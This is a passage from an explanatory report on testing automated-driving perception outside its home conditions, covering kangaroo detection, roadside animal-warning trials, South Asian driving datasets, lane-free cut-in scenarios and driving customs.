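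The delay in braking is smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² once its estimated time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds, and first detects the kangaroo at the top of its hop. With the true distance, it would brake at once and hit the animal at 31 km/h, if the animal was still in the way. With the estimated distance, it would brake 0.2 seconds later and hit the animal at 42 km/h. This is clearly worse, but the distance estimate is correct again each time the kangaroo lands. If Volvo's system was failing to detect kangaroos at all, this delay was probably not the only cause, and discarded tracks or unfamiliar outlines may have mattered more.

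Stereo cameras avoid the error because they compare two pictures taken side by side. If the cameras are a distance $b$ apart and have focal length $f$, an object at distance $Z$ shifts between the pictures by $d = fb/Z$, so the software can calculate $Z$ without knowing where the animal's feet are. Lidar times the return of a laser pulse, and radar does much the same with radio waves. All three measure the distance to the animal whether or not it is on the ground.

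The system that Volvo described in 2015 had a radar, which complicates the usual story. The car may have waited for the camera and the radar to agree before it braked, though this is only a guess. If so, it would have treated detections at 49 m and 30 m as two separate, unconfirmed objects. Lidar might have resolved the disagreement. Volvo later fitted it to the EX90, but Smy reports in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that the company has dropped it for 2026.

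### An entry without the right property

Kangaroos fit into existing categories. The six-layer model can include them among the dynamic objects of layer 4, and the American crash typology has an "animal crash" category.

But a simulated kangaroo with the right size, speed and direction will never produce the error in the table if it glides across the road with its feet on the surface, because the simulation leaves out the height of the feet above the road and how it changes. The six-layer model doesn't rule this property out, since anyone watching could see it. However, the tester has to know to add it, and someone who has only watched moose walk across a road has little reason to think of it.

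Adding "kangaroo" to a test taxonomy helps in testing detectors that rely on learned outlines, because they need pictures of kangaroos and not of animals in general. The category alone does little to expose the distance error, which depends on the height of the animal's feet above the road. If a tester adds "kangaroo" but models it as a small deer, the test will still miss this error. Adding the height of the feet also covers wallabies, a deer in mid-leap, and any animal standing on a bank half a metre above the road, for which the formula gives exactly the same error.

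Volvo's current documents list animals without describing how they move. Volvo Cars' *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, from the manual for the EX30 sold in Australia, includes animals among the obstacles the car may identify. It then lists factors that can prevent identification, including the size and speed of animals, objects that blend in with the background, and objects that accelerate particularly fast. These factors fit kangaroos fairly well, though the manual does not name them.

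In August 2026, Bouchaala reported in *Votre Volvo va prévenir les autres conducteurs qu'un animal traverse la route* that a software update lets Volvo's EX60, EX90 and ES90 warn one another about large animals. Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals* gives deer and sheep as examples. A sheep is much closer in size to a kangaroo than a moose is, so size may no longer be the obstacle it was, but Volvo does not seem to have announced that its cars can now handle the way kangaroos hop. Åsa Haglund, Volvo's head of safety, told Autocar that drivers stop trusting a system if every second warning makes no sense. That is a reason for Volvo to wait until detection is reliable, and it is a stronger reason for a function that brakes hard on a highway.

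### Training a detector on synthetic kangaroos

Training software to recognise an animal by its shape usually takes thousands of labelled images. Very few existed for kangaroos on roads, and earlier research on other animals was not much help. *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi, 2018) reviews some of that research. One team wanted to test a heat-sensing camera on moose but used an Icelandic horse with a rider as a substitute, and the horse stood still in most of the tests. Another team trained and tuned its software only on large animals seen side-on, in full view and in daylight. Kangaroo collisions usually happen at dusk or at night, with animals coming from either side of the road, so the test conditions were wrong for Australia. Kangaroos' hopping is a further difference.

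Saleh and colleagues, at Deakin University in Australia, generated images of kangaroos by computer. They used motion capture to record real kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, and applied the recordings to a three-dimensional model in four simulated highway scenes. They emphasised hopping and reproduced typical collisions, in which a kangaroo stands or walks beside the road, or behind a tree, and then suddenly hops across. Virtual cameras at about the height of a car's camera, 10 to 50 m from the animals, produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.

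They chose depth data partly because a collision-avoidance system needs distances, which a single colour camera measures less reliably than stereo cameras or lidar. Hopping still changes the animal's outline, but the distance comes straight from the sensor, so the system doesn't need the ground as a reference.

The researchers trained two neural networks of different sizes and compared them with an older method that looks for typical patterns of edges. They scored all three by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the software misses animals or reports ones that are not there.

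| Method | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Older edge-based method | 54.5 | 20.0 |
| Smaller neural network | 89.3 | 54.7 |
| Larger neural network | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The team took just over 250 real images with a Microsoft Kinect at night in an urban setting. None of the methods had trained on real images, so 86.2 was a very good result for the larger network. The smaller network was less than 3 points behind on synthetic kangaroos but more than 31 points behind on real ones. The real images were worth collecting because nobody could have predicted that gap from the simulation alone.

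The Kinect, a video-game sensor, measures depth over only a few metres, so the test on real data is weak evidence of how well the method would work for an animal 30 m ahead on a highway. The larger network processed only nine images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car at 80 km/h would travel about 2.5 m between images. Because Saleh and colleagues scored each image separately, they did not test whether a car could track a kangaroo through a hop and brake in time.

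Their network is old, and better ones exist. The experiment is still useful as history because it addresses the points of both Abrahamsson and Magnusson. People could map what kangaroos look like without real pictures, but only if they knew they had to record the hop.

### Why safety ratings have no animal

Car makers pay close attention to safety ratings, so testing for kangaroo detection would be an obvious way to get it into cars. ANCAP, the Australian and New Zealand safety rating programme, had not tested for it by May 2024. That month its engineer Sam Deylen spoke at a symposium on wildlife collisions. The slides, Deylen (2024), *ANCAP's Testing of Active Safety Features*, list five "collision partners" that cars had to recognise in the tests: a car, a motorcyclist, a bicyclist, an adult pedestrian and a child pedestrian. They also cite figures from two insurers, in which kangaroos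 made up 83 percent of reported animal collisions in 2018 and 85 percent in 2023.

Both percentages are shares of what customers reported, and people are much more likely to report hitting a kangaroo that damaged their car than hitting a possum. Better data are hard to find. Helena Bender told the Parliament of Victoria (2025) that neither Victoria nor Australia as a whole has a central system for recording animals hit by vehicles.

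The most familiar number in this field is uncertain. CarAdvice reported more than 20,000 insurance claims for collisions with kangaroos in 2009, citing the NRMA, an Australian motoring association. Volvo's 2015 announcement, also citing the NRMA, gave a figure of over 20,000 kangaroo strikes every year. Saleh and colleagues then reported more than 20,000 collisions for 2015 alone. Later sources probably repeated one count of claims without its date and treated it as a count of crashes, though these could be separate counts that happen to agree. Testers who wanted to weight scenarios by frequency would have to start from figures like these.

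Deylen's slides also show how much work goes into a valid target. It has to look realistic to every sensor a car might use, or a manufacturer's car could do well in the test and badly on the road, or the reverse. ANCAP's dummy car is made of printed vinyl and foam panels with a thin metallic film sewn between the layers, so that its radar echo matches a real hatchback's from every angle. The dummy pedestrians' proportions come from a very large database of human measurements, and their gait comes from videos of people walking. Their infrared and radar reflections have to vary within set limits as the legs move.

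A kangaroo target would need the same groundwork. Its developers would have to measure how fur reflects infrared light and how the body reflects radar, from all sides, at rest and in motion. They would have to decide which kangaroo to copy, since Deylen notes that marsupials come in all shapes and sizes. The target would also have to hop. ANCAP moves its pedestrian dummies on a platform or a belt, which keeps them at a constant height. A kangaroo dummy on the same platform would test whether cars recognise the shape, but not whether they can handle the hopping that made the animal difficult for Volvo.

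It is unclear whether the effort is worth it. Of the 1,185 people who died on Australian roads in 2022, 770 died in regional or remote areas, and 375 of those deaths were in single-vehicle crashes. Some of these drivers presumably hit an animal or swerved to avoid one, but the slides list animals among many possible factors, including fatigue, speed and poor roads, and give no number for them. Manufacturers may also be reluctant. In 2016 Pickett warned the committee in New South Wales that Australia buys a very small share of the world's cars, and that a unique local rule could keep technology out of the country. He was talking about laws, and the objection is weaker for a voluntary rating, but a company would still have to pay for development that helps it in one small market.

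Deylen described marsupials as incredibly hard, but not impossible, for today's common safety systems to detect. ANCAP does not appear to have announced an animal target since then. ANCAP's *Volvo EX90* (2025) rates a car from the company that went to Tidbinbilla, and lists emergency braking for other cars, vulnerable road users, junctions, reversing and head-on crashes. According to CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*, the new protocols check whether systems work as well at night and in rain as in daylight. Better detection in the dark could also help with kangaroos, though no test includes them.

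### Warnings from the roadside

Another option is to put the detector beside the road where animals often cross. *The Development and Performance Testing of a LAARMA* (Shan, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Large Animal Activated Roadside Monitoring and Alert system in Far North Queensland. It detects cassowaries, large flightless birds whose survival is threatened partly by traffic. When one is on or near the road, an electronic sign lights up with a warning to slow down.

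*Endangered Alert* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes the equipment: two colour cameras for near and far views, a thermal camera for the night, and a small computer. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *The Development and Performance Testing of a Large Animal Activated Roadside Monitoring* gives the target range as 200 to 300 m, and the finished system monitors up to 200 m.

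Like Saleh's team, the researchers had too few pictures. During the trial they recorded over 60,000 vehicles, but only about 17 cassowaries a week. They first cut cassowaries out of pictures from the web and pasted them into photographs of the site. Once an initial model was running at the roadside, it sent a selection of its images, 1.5 percent of everything the system recorded, to a larger model on a cloud server. The larger model labelled them automatically, and the team used the labels to retrain the roadside model.

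The larger model matches pictures with words, but it had learned little about cassowaries. Li and colleagues therefore had it search for related terms as well, such as "flightless bird". On a public image collection, this improved detection for 17 of 19 kinds of object. It made detection worse for sheep and cows, because the additional terms for sheep included llamas and ibexes, which the model started to confuse with sheep.

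After three months of collecting data, the team switched on the sign for May and June 2024. Between March and the end of June they verified 287 sightings by hand. The main results were:

- The system responded to 97 percent of the events in which a cassowary was present during the on-road trial.
- Within 100 m, the average share of cassowaries that the model detected rose from 4.2 percent for the first version to 78.5 percent for the tenth and last.
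- When the sign was lit, traffic slowed by 3.4 and 4.3 km/h at two points on the approach, and by 5.1 and 6.3 km/h at two points in the zone where the birds were. The speed limit was 60 km/h.

The first two numbers are compatible because a bird usually stays in view for many images, and the system only has to detect it in some of them. The 97 percent figure accounts for missed birds but not false alarms. The reduction in speed is modest, but a few km/h can matter a good deal when an animal is already on the road.

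Before the trial, 51 people drove a simulated version of the route. They slowed significantly on the approach to the sign, but not in the zone with the birds. On the real road, the larger speed reductions were in that zone. The two settings differed in many ways, so the simulator was not necessarily badly designed, but anyone who relied on it alone would have wrongly expected the main benefit on the approach.

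A roadside detector has an easier task than a car. Its cameras stay fixed on the same short stretch of road, and its sign shows the same message whether the bird is 40 or 60 m away. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a moving car could do the same. The team's method of building its training set should transfer more readily, because a car maker trying to detect a rare local animal would also have too few pictures of it.

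New South Wales has adapted the idea for kangaroos. The NSW Government's *Wildlife protection at the heart of road technology trials* announced that engineers would train cameras to identify kangaroos, koalas and wombats at a site in western Sydney, as part of a $500,000 programme that also tested lighter road surfaces. *AI-Assisted Roadside Signage Trial to Reduce Wildlife Vehicle Collisions* (Ravallion, 2026) describes the next step, a trial on the Monaro Highway south of Canberra, where most wildlife collisions involve kangaroos, wombats and deer. The trial combines thermal and optical cameras with a smart sign and builds on the Queensland project.

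A local campaigner's petition update, *AI signage trial starts on a Michelago to Bredbo 13km stretch* (Streatfeild, 2026), reported at the end of July 2026 that the trial had begun. Lady Freethinker, an animal-advocacy site, gives the length as 300 metres, not 13 kilometres. Perhaps the cameras watch a shorter stretch within the longer one. The sign reads "ANIMAL ON ROAD SLOW DOWN". In Queensland, more of the drivers researchers consulted thought a sign would work better if it named the animal, but that is harder to do where three or more species cross.

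The Queensland results may not hold even this far away. Streatfeild says drivers on the Monaro Highway cruise at 100 km/h, and worries that regular drivers will get used to the sign. The system also has to recognise several species, including kangaroos, which hop. Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, will judge the trial mainly by whether drivers hit fewer animals. It needs reliable counts of collisions from before the sign went up to make that comparison, but Ravallion says the work of consolidating the state's wildlife-strike records is recent.

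## Dense mixed traffic in South Asia

City traffic in South Asia can be very different from Australian highway traffic, both in its mix of vehicles and in how drivers use lanes. *Beyond Lanes* (Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues, 2026) used drone recordings of a main road in Chennai, in southern India, to track 5,891 vehicles over 36 minutes. About 71 percent were two-wheelers, 20 percent were cars, 7 percent were auto-rickshaws (small three-wheeled taxis), and about 1.5 percent were commercial vehicles. The road has three lanes in each direction, but drivers fit in wherever there is room.

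In South Asia's mixed traffic, vehicles of very different sizes and speeds share the road with pedestrians and animals. A taxonomy written in a country where most vehicles are cars may have no entry for the auto-rickshaw, but a tester who has seen one can easily add it. Even people and buses can look different enough to confuse software trained elsewhere. The usual terms for manoeuvres may not fit, because many are defined on the assumption that every vehicle is in a lane.

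### The Indian Driving Dataset

Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) made an early and detailed measurement in *IDD*. Their Indian Driving Dataset has 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Annotators outlined everything in each image and gave each outlined area one of 34 labels. Many labels match those of Cityscapes, a widely used German dataset of city streets. The new ones include auto-rickshaws, animals, billboards and curbs.

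Varma and colleagues also divided the flat ground beside the road into two labels, one for ground that a car could drive on, though perhaps not safely, and one for ground that it could not. German streets usually end at a barrier or a pavement, so this distinction matters little in Cityscapes. Models trained on Cityscapes often labelled the muddy roadside in Indian images as road.

Before labelling any Indian images, the annotators practised by relabelling Cityscapes images and checking where they differed from the original labels, repeating this until they agreed on more than 95 percent. This makes comparisons between the two datasets much fairer, because differences in scores are less likely to come from different habits of drawing outlines. It also means that the Indian labels began as German ones with additions. If a feature of Indian streets fitted a German label badly, but not badly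 enough for anyone to object, the annotators would have learned to use that label anyway.

The team then tested how well a model trained in one place works in another. The model labels every pixel of an image. Its score for one label is the number of pixels it labelled correctly, divided by the number to which either the model or the annotators gave that label. The average over all labels is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU, which runs from 0 to 100. Varma and colleagues trained the same network separately on each of four datasets and compared the results on the 16 labels that all four share. Some of the scores were:

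| Label | Trained and tested on Cityscapes | Trained on Cityscapes, tested in India | Trained and tested in India | Trained in India, tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 72 | 92 | 81 |
| Sidewalk | 84 | 22 | 68 | 26 |
| Person | 81 | 30 | 73 | 74 |
| Car | 94 | 58 | 89 | 85 |
| Bus | 78 | 19 | 78 | 17 |
| All 16 labels (mIoU) | 76 | 34 | 70 | 49 |

The fall from 76 to 34 may be partly because Indian images are harder for any model, so it is safer to compare two models on the same images. The Cityscapes model was far behind the Indian model on Indian images, by 36 points, and the Indian model was 27 points behind on Cityscapes images. The second gap may be smaller because the Indian dataset is about twice as large.

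The losses are also uneven. The Indian model recognised people as well in Cityscapes images as in Indian ones, while the Cityscapes model's score for people dropped from 81 on its own images to 30 on Indian ones. For buses, both models did equally badly on the other's images. Indian and German buses apparently look different, whereas the Indian images seem to contain enough variety in people to cover most of those seen on German streets. A model trained on American images from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset did about as badly as the German one, scoring 32 on Indian images and 60 on American ones.

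All 16 labels in the comparison already exist in Cityscapes, so these numbers cannot show whether a category is missing. A model trained on Cityscapes cannot label anything an auto-rickshaw, but the comparison does not score auto-rickshaws. At most, the model's score for cars falls slightly if it mistakes a rickshaw for one. The drop therefore measures how much familiar things differ in appearance and frequency between datasets, and any harm from missing categories is additional.

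The frequency of a class can alone change its score. A model that finds 80 percent of the motorcycle pixels in an image and mistakes 1 percent of all other pixels for motorcycle scores 67 if motorcycles fill 5 percent of the image, but only 40 if they fill 1 percent. This effect may have lowered the sidewalk score, since many Indian roads lack sidewalks. But it can't explain most of the drop to 22, because the Indian model scored 68 on the same sidewalks.

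The dataset also has "fallback" labels for things too ambiguous for any other label. The one for vehicles let annotators label unusual vehicles, but even a locally trained model had trouble recognizing them, scoring below 25 on this label and three others.

### Has the gap closed?

The network in that experiment is long out of date, and models now transfer much better between road datasets. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares models trained on video game scenes and then tested on labelling photographs of real roads. An older method averaged about 41 across three sets of photographs, while a method built on DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on a very large collection of images, averaged 66. But the three sets were Cityscapes, Berkeley Deep Drive and Mapillary Vistas, and did not include the Indian dataset.

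Newer scores on the Indian images can mislead. In *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, Renji, K and colleagues (2025) trained and tested several networks on these images, with the labels merged into seven broad ones. The best network reached an mIoU of about 65 on the test images, whereas Varma and colleagues had reached 86 with seven labels in 2018. Renji's team had little computing power and shrank the images to a quarter of their width, so the lower score isn't evidence that Indian roads have become harder. It also doesn't measure how well models transfer from other countries, because the networks were both trained and tested on Indian data.

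Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2018 image test with current models. The nearest equivalent uses lidar. Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2026), in *BhopalMLS*, scanned about 10 km of narrow streets around a market in Bhopal, in central India. They gave the points 62 detailed labels and merged these into 12 for their main tests. Then they fine-tuned two foundation models for lidar data on the Bhopal scans and on four other datasets, and tested each result elsewhere. The mIoU scores for one of them, Utonia, were:

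| Other dataset | Labels compared | Trained and tested there | Trained there, tested in Bhopal | Trained in Bhopal, tested there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 7 | 88 | 52 | 77 |
| Paris and Lille | 11 | 85 | 27 | 56 |
| Germany | 9 | 77 | 36 | 40 |
| India, semi-urban | 12 | 67 | 34 | 57 |

The German model fell from 77 to 36, almost the same drop as the Cityscapes model's from 76 to 34 eight years earlier. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the sensors, labels and task all differ. The second foundation model, Concerto, fell to 12 on the same test. Chauhan and colleagues do not base their argument on the German data, because a lidar on a moving car produces much sparser scans than the one they carried through Bhopal on foot and on a slow two-wheeler. But the French scans are denser than theirs, and the French model did even worse.

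The last row shows that the gap can also appear within a country. A model trained in a greener, more open part of India lost half its score in the market streets of Bhopal. Local data collected in one Indian district may therefore be wrong for the next.

Chauhan and colleagues also investigated why the Bhopal model performs better on other datasets than the other models do. They retrained it on four selections from the Bhopal scans, each with the same number of labelled points. One selection was random and served as the baseline. When they kept only the most common subtype under each label, so that every "vehicle" was a two-wheeler, the average score on the other datasets fell by 13 points. Keeping only streets with a regular shape made no difference. When they again kept one subtype per label but chose cars instead of two-wheelers, the average recovered 7.5 of the 13 points, and vehicle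 scores rose from 4–14 to 70–95.

A model whose only training examples of "vehicle" are two-wheelers will miss cars in Toronto. Likewise, a model trained mainly on cars should miss auto-rickshaws and hand carts in Bhopal, although testing this properly would require adding rickshaws to the Canadian data. A checklist would show no gap, since both datasets have an entry for vehicles. Scoring with the shared label does count missed rickshaws as errors, because Bhopal's "vehicle" includes them, whereas the 16 narrower labels in the 2018 test could not capture this failure.

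Street cameras show a similar pattern. In *BMD-45*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) collected about 46,000 images from 3,679 public cameras in Bengaluru (formerly Bangalore) and sorted the vehicles into 14 classes. They tested detectors on three classes shared with a Chinese highway dataset: cars, buses and vans. A detector trained on the Chinese images had an average precision of 33.6 out of 100, compared with 83.8 for the same detector trained on the Bengaluru images.

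Some of that difference comes from factors other than the country. The Chinese images show highways at only 24 locations, and the local detector was trained on images from the same camera network as the test images. Sharma and colleagues also tested detectors trained on the Indian Driving Dataset, part of which comes from the same city, but the best scored only 46 on a separate set of Bengaluru images. The dataset's cameras are mounted on a car, while street cameras look down from poles. A difference of a few metres in camera height can therefore lower a detector's score, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a change of country.

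None of these results shows much improvement since 2018 for a model trained elsewhere and used without local data. With local data, recent models do well, scoring 71 in Bhopal and 84 in Bengaluru. This is encouraging for manufacturers that know they need local data and can afford to collect them, but less so for those that rely on good results from their home market.

### Distance and behaviour

A driving system also has to know how far away objects are and what they will do next. For *IDD-3D*, Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2022) drove around Hyderabad with six cameras and a lidar and drew three-dimensional boxes around the objects they recorded. The dataset has 15,500 annotated lidar frames, 223,000 boxes and 17 classes. Some frames contain 50 to 60 objects or more, whereas 20 to 30 counts as dense in other datasets. Most of the objects are within 25 m of the car, which leaves little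 time to react.

Dokania and colleagues use only ten of the 17 classes for training and testing. They set aside the other seven as miscellaneous, so their benchmark does not measure detection of these objects. A dataset can therefore add a missing category to its taxonomy without testing whether systems detect it.

The best detector averaged 52 out of 100 across the ten classes, again after training on local data. It scored 67 on cars but only 22 on pedestrians. Dokania and colleagues had first trained it on nuScenes, a dataset from the United States and Singapore. Without that earlier training, it averaged 50. The effect was larger in some individual classes, where the foreign data raised the score on buses from 59 to 78 and lowered the score on pedestrians from 29 to 22. In the 2018 images, buses had been among the classes that transferred worst. Perhaps they transfer better here because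 lidar records their shape but not their paint.

*METEOR* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on behaviour. It contains 1,250 one-minute clips recorded in and around Hyderabad, with 16 types of moving road user and labels for rare events such as overtaking, zigzagging and running a red light. A leading method for recognising what people do in films scored 30.0 on film clips but 6.1 on these behaviours. This gap is weak evidence about India in particular, because film actors are large, clearly visible and all human. The method was also trained on the Indian clips, so its low score does not measure transfer from other data.

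Chandra and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that dense traffic is partly to blame for poor detection. One detector scored 27.0 in medium traffic and 19.3 in heavy traffic, but only 19.0 in light traffic. Other differences between the clips, such as weather or time of day, may have mattered more.

One of the labels in METEOR is "lane change without lane markings". Annotators presumably applied it by imagining where the lanes would be, but two annotators could easily imagine them in different places. The label for driving in the wrong lane is less ambiguous because it means using the side of the road meant for oncoming traffic, and people can usually agree on which side that is even without markings.

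*MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) moved the camera onto motorised two-wheelers. Its 949 clips come from more than 50 hours of riding in India, and each contains one manoeuvre. More than half of the 31,000 vehicles tracked in the clips were also two-wheelers. A model receives the start of a clip and has to choose one of seven manoeuvres: going straight, turning left, turning right, changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right, slowing or stopping, and making a U-turn. Always answering "left turn" would be correct 31 percent of the time.

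Given half of each clip, models that had not trained on these data got between 10 and 41 percent right, even those built specifically for driving. Paturkar and colleagues then lightly fine-tuned two of them on Indian clips, which raised one from 30 to 68 percent and the other from 34 to 76 percent. The two have the same design, but the better one had also trained on driving data from elsewhere, which probably helped once it had some local examples. All the models had at most ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the strongest models now available might need less tuning. Given only the first fifth of a clip, neither tuned model beat the best of the older video networks, which got 51 percent right.

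The seven manoeuvres do not include weaving through traffic, one of the most typical movements of two-wheelers. Paturkar and colleagues explain that they needed manoeuvres with an identifiable beginning to test early prediction, and weaving has none. This was a sensible choice for their purpose, but it makes the benchmark less complete for two-wheelers. They did mark 457 of the clips as having "weak traffic structure", which means that vehicles often depart from the lanes. Testers can use this label to find clips that lanes describe poorly, but it does not describe how the vehicles move instead.

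Most of this work comes from India. *RoadscapesQA* (2026) adds about 9,000 images from cities and villages in southern India, with questions and answers about them. *Eyes All Around* (2026) describes another recent collection, DriveIndia, which consists mainly of colour images. For Bangladesh, *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) describes two sets of more than 20,000 images each, one filmed from the driver's perspective and the other taken from traffic videos in Dhaka. It builds on both by labelling the type of hazard, how soon it could become dangerous, how serious it is and what a careful driver should do.

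None of these datasets covers Pakistan, Sri Lanka or Nepal. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Indian vehicle classes suit neighbouring countries well, because the same types of vehicle are used there. That is a good reason to reuse the labels, but the results from Bhopal give some reason to doubt that a model trained in India would work in Karachi or Kathmandu.

### A cut-in without lanes

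More images of auto-rickshaws will not help if a test scenario's description of what they do makes no sense. One standard scenario for testing automated driving systems is the cut-in, in which another vehicle leaves its lane and enters the lane of the car under test a short distance ahead. The tester varies factors such as the distance between the vehicles when the other one crosses the line, the difference in their speeds and the duration of the lane change.

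Take a carriageway 7 m wide, marked as two lanes in the same direction. On it are an auto-rickshaw 1.3 m wide, a car 1.7 m wide and two motorcycles, each 0.7 m wide. (These are round figures for the example.) Together the vehicles take up 4.4 m. If they travel side by side with 0.4 m between them, the three gaps take up another 1.2 m, and 0.7 m remains at each edge. Four vehicles now fit abreast on a road marked for two:

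| Vehicle | Position, measured from the left edge |
|---|---|
| Auto-rickshaw | 0.7–2.0 m |
| Car under test | 2.4–4.1 m |
| Inner motorcycle | 4.5–5.2 m |
| Outer motorcycle | 5.6–6.3 m |

The lane line is at 3.5 m, underneath the car. Suppose the inner motorcycle pulls 8 m ahead and starts to drift left at 0.5 m/s. After 0.8 seconds its left side is in line with the car's right side, and from then on it is in the car's way. Its left side reaches the lane line after 2.0 seconds, and its centre crosses the line after 2.7. A tester could reasonably choose either moment as the start of the cut-in, but both come more than a second after the danger began. At 30 km/h, the car travels 10 m between the start of the danger and the earlier of these moments.

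The rider might also stop drifting after 1.5 seconds. The motorcycle would then occupy the strip from 3.75 to 4.45 m and block 35 cm of the car's path. It would not have touched the line, so this would not be a cut-in by the usual definition. If the motorcycle braked hard, the car could hit it in a situation the test programme does not include.

It is also unclear which lane the car is in. Its centre is at 3.25 m, so software that goes by the centre of a vehicle puts it in the left lane, beside an auto-rickshaw. If the car moves only 30 cm to the right, the software records a lane change, which counts as a cut-in on every vehicle behind it in the right lane.

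Some parameters of the cut-in survive on this road and others do not:

| Parameter | What happens to it here | What a tester could record instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lane in which the other vehicle starts | Several vehicles share a lane, and one is in both | Distance from the edge of the road |
| Moment of crossing the line | Comes too late, or never | Moment when the two paths begin to overlap |
| Distance ahead at the crossing | Has no value if there is no crossing | Distance ahead when the overlap begins |
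| Duration of the lane change | Has no clear start or end | Sideways speed and final overlap |
| Difference in speed | Keeps its meaning | The same |

Widening the range of distances would not be enough, because the frame of reference itself fails. A search could try every possible distance at the crossing and still never produce the motorcycle that stops short of the line. The paint makes this failure harder to notice, since two observers would agree on where the line is. A tester would discover the problem much sooner on an unmarked road.

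### What traffic engineers measure instead

Traffic engineers have studied roads like this for years and have largely stopped using the lane as their unit of analysis. Agrawal and colleagues call the traffic "disordered", meaning that drivers pay little attention to lanes and vehicles differ greatly in size. On the road in Chennai, they fitted a smooth curve to a lane marking and recorded how far each vehicle had travelled along the curve and how far it was to one side. They used the marking only as a reference for measuring position, so the method works even if drivers ignore it.

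These positions and the size of each vehicle are enough to calculate the gap on either side and work out who is following whom. In lane traffic, a driver follows the next vehicle in the same lane. Studies that Agrawal and colleagues review instead look for a vehicle ahead whose width overlaps with the follower's. In the example above, the car begins to follow the motorcycle after 0.8 seconds, regardless of the lane markings. A driver can change leader within seconds or respond to several vehicles at once. Agrawal and colleagues measured time gaps only in steady conditions, because figures from pairs that are still changing could distort a model of how people drive.

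Agrawal and colleagues compared their automatic tracks, measured from the air, with 35 vehicles that they had followed by hand. The average error was about 5 cm sideways and 23 cm along the road. The sideways error is small enough for measuring a 40 cm gap between neighbouring vehicles, but the error along the road is less adequate for measuring the distance between two motorcycles in a queue.

The engineers also need to describe the traffic as a whole. The usual density, in vehicles per kilometre of lane, makes no sense if nobody keeps to the lanes, so Agrawal and colleagues use density per square metre. They watch a patch of road of length $dx$ and width $dy$ for a time $dt$. If vehicle $n$ spends time $T_n$ in the patch and moves by $\vec{d}_n$, which has a forward and a sideways part, then the density $\rho$ and the average velocity $\vec{V}$ are

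$$\rho = \frac{\sum_n T_n}{dx\,dy\,dt}, \qquad \vec{V} = \frac{\sum_n \vec{d}_n}{\sum_n T_n}$$

Each patch of road is 20 m long and 3 m wide, and is observed for 30 seconds. If ten vehicles pass through a patch and each takes 6 seconds, they spend 60 seconds there in total. Dividing this by the patch's area times the observation time (60 / 1800) gives a density of 0.033 vehicles per square metre, or two vehicles in the patch on average. The vehicles travel 200 m in total, so their average forward speed is 200 / 60, or 3.3 m/s. If each vehicle also drifts half a metre to the left, the average sideways speed is about 0.08 m/s.

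Such averages can hide sideways movement. If five of ten vehicles drift left and the other five drift right by the same amount, the average is zero, even though the vehicles may all have been squeezing past one another. The averages can help a tester check whether simulated traffic flows like real traffic, but to build a single dangerous scenario, the tester needs to know the gaps and overlaps between individual vehicles.

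### Is the traffic chaotic?

Visitors often call such traffic chaotic, but one could argue that it only seems so because it has not yet been described. Testers could then keep their frame of reference and would only need more data about how people drive in Chennai or Dhaka.

Engineers have found many regularities in South Asia's dense mixed traffic. Congestion in Chennai forms stop-and-go waves that travel backwards through the queue, much as they do on roads where drivers keep to their lanes. Studies across many kinds of roads put the speed of these waves at about 12 to 20 km/h. Agrawal and colleagues measured the waves directly from vehicle movements and found similar dynamics despite the mix of vehicles and their constant sideways movement.

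Drivers' choices also follow patterns. Earlier studies reviewed by Agrawal and colleagues found that two-wheelers and auto-rickshaws leave smaller and more variable gaps than cars and heavy vehicles do. Small vehicles filter through openings that larger ones cannot use, and some researchers have modelled this as flow through a porous material. Drivers' positions across the road depend on how busy it is. Many drivers follow slightly to one side of the vehicle ahead. This may leave them a way out if it stops, which would partly explain the short following distances.

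Engineers found the patterns in gaps by measuring widths, overlaps and positions across the road. More data in the old terms would not have revealed them, since even a million recorded lane changes from Chennai would leave out a motorcycle that blocks 35 cm of a car's path without crossing a line. These patterns support the case for changing the terms, because looking for better ones would be pointless if the traffic had no order.

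Lanes are still useful for some purposes. To estimate the speed of the traffic waves, Agrawal and colleagues returned to ordinary one-dimensional quantities and ignored sideways movement. This works because a wave involves hundreds of vehicles and travels along the road. It would not work for a near miss between two vehicles, which depends on a few centimetres of sideways distance.

The evidence for these regularities is limited. The Chennai recordings cover 550 m of one road on one dry morning, and most earlier datasets contain little heavy congestion. Gaps may differ in rain, at night or in a smaller town. Gap measurements also don't explain who gives way at a junction, where drivers follow unwritten rules. Still, testers can now measure how closely motorcycles pass cars in Chennai and use the results as a range in a test.

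Terms such as overlap would also work on a German motorway. A car that changes lanes there begins to overlap with the path of the car behind shortly after it crosses the line, so a test based on overlap would still include the ordinary cut-in. A test based on lanes, however, leaves out much of what happens in Chennai's traffic.

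## Driving customs and informal road use

A tester who measures gaps and overlaps in Chennai can learn how closely motorcycles pass cars, but not which driver gives way when two meet at a junction. That depends on three things a taxonomy can easily confuse: the written rule (what the law requires), practice (what people usually do) and expectation (what each road user thinks the others are about to do).

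The official meaning of a headlight flash can differ from how drivers use it and how others interpret it. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) points out that under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should flash only to let others know they are there. In practice, drivers often flash to invite someone else to go first, or to make the car in front move aside. Anyone who sees a flash has to guess what it means, and a driver from Italy, where a flash can replace the horn, may guess differently.

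### One junction in two countries

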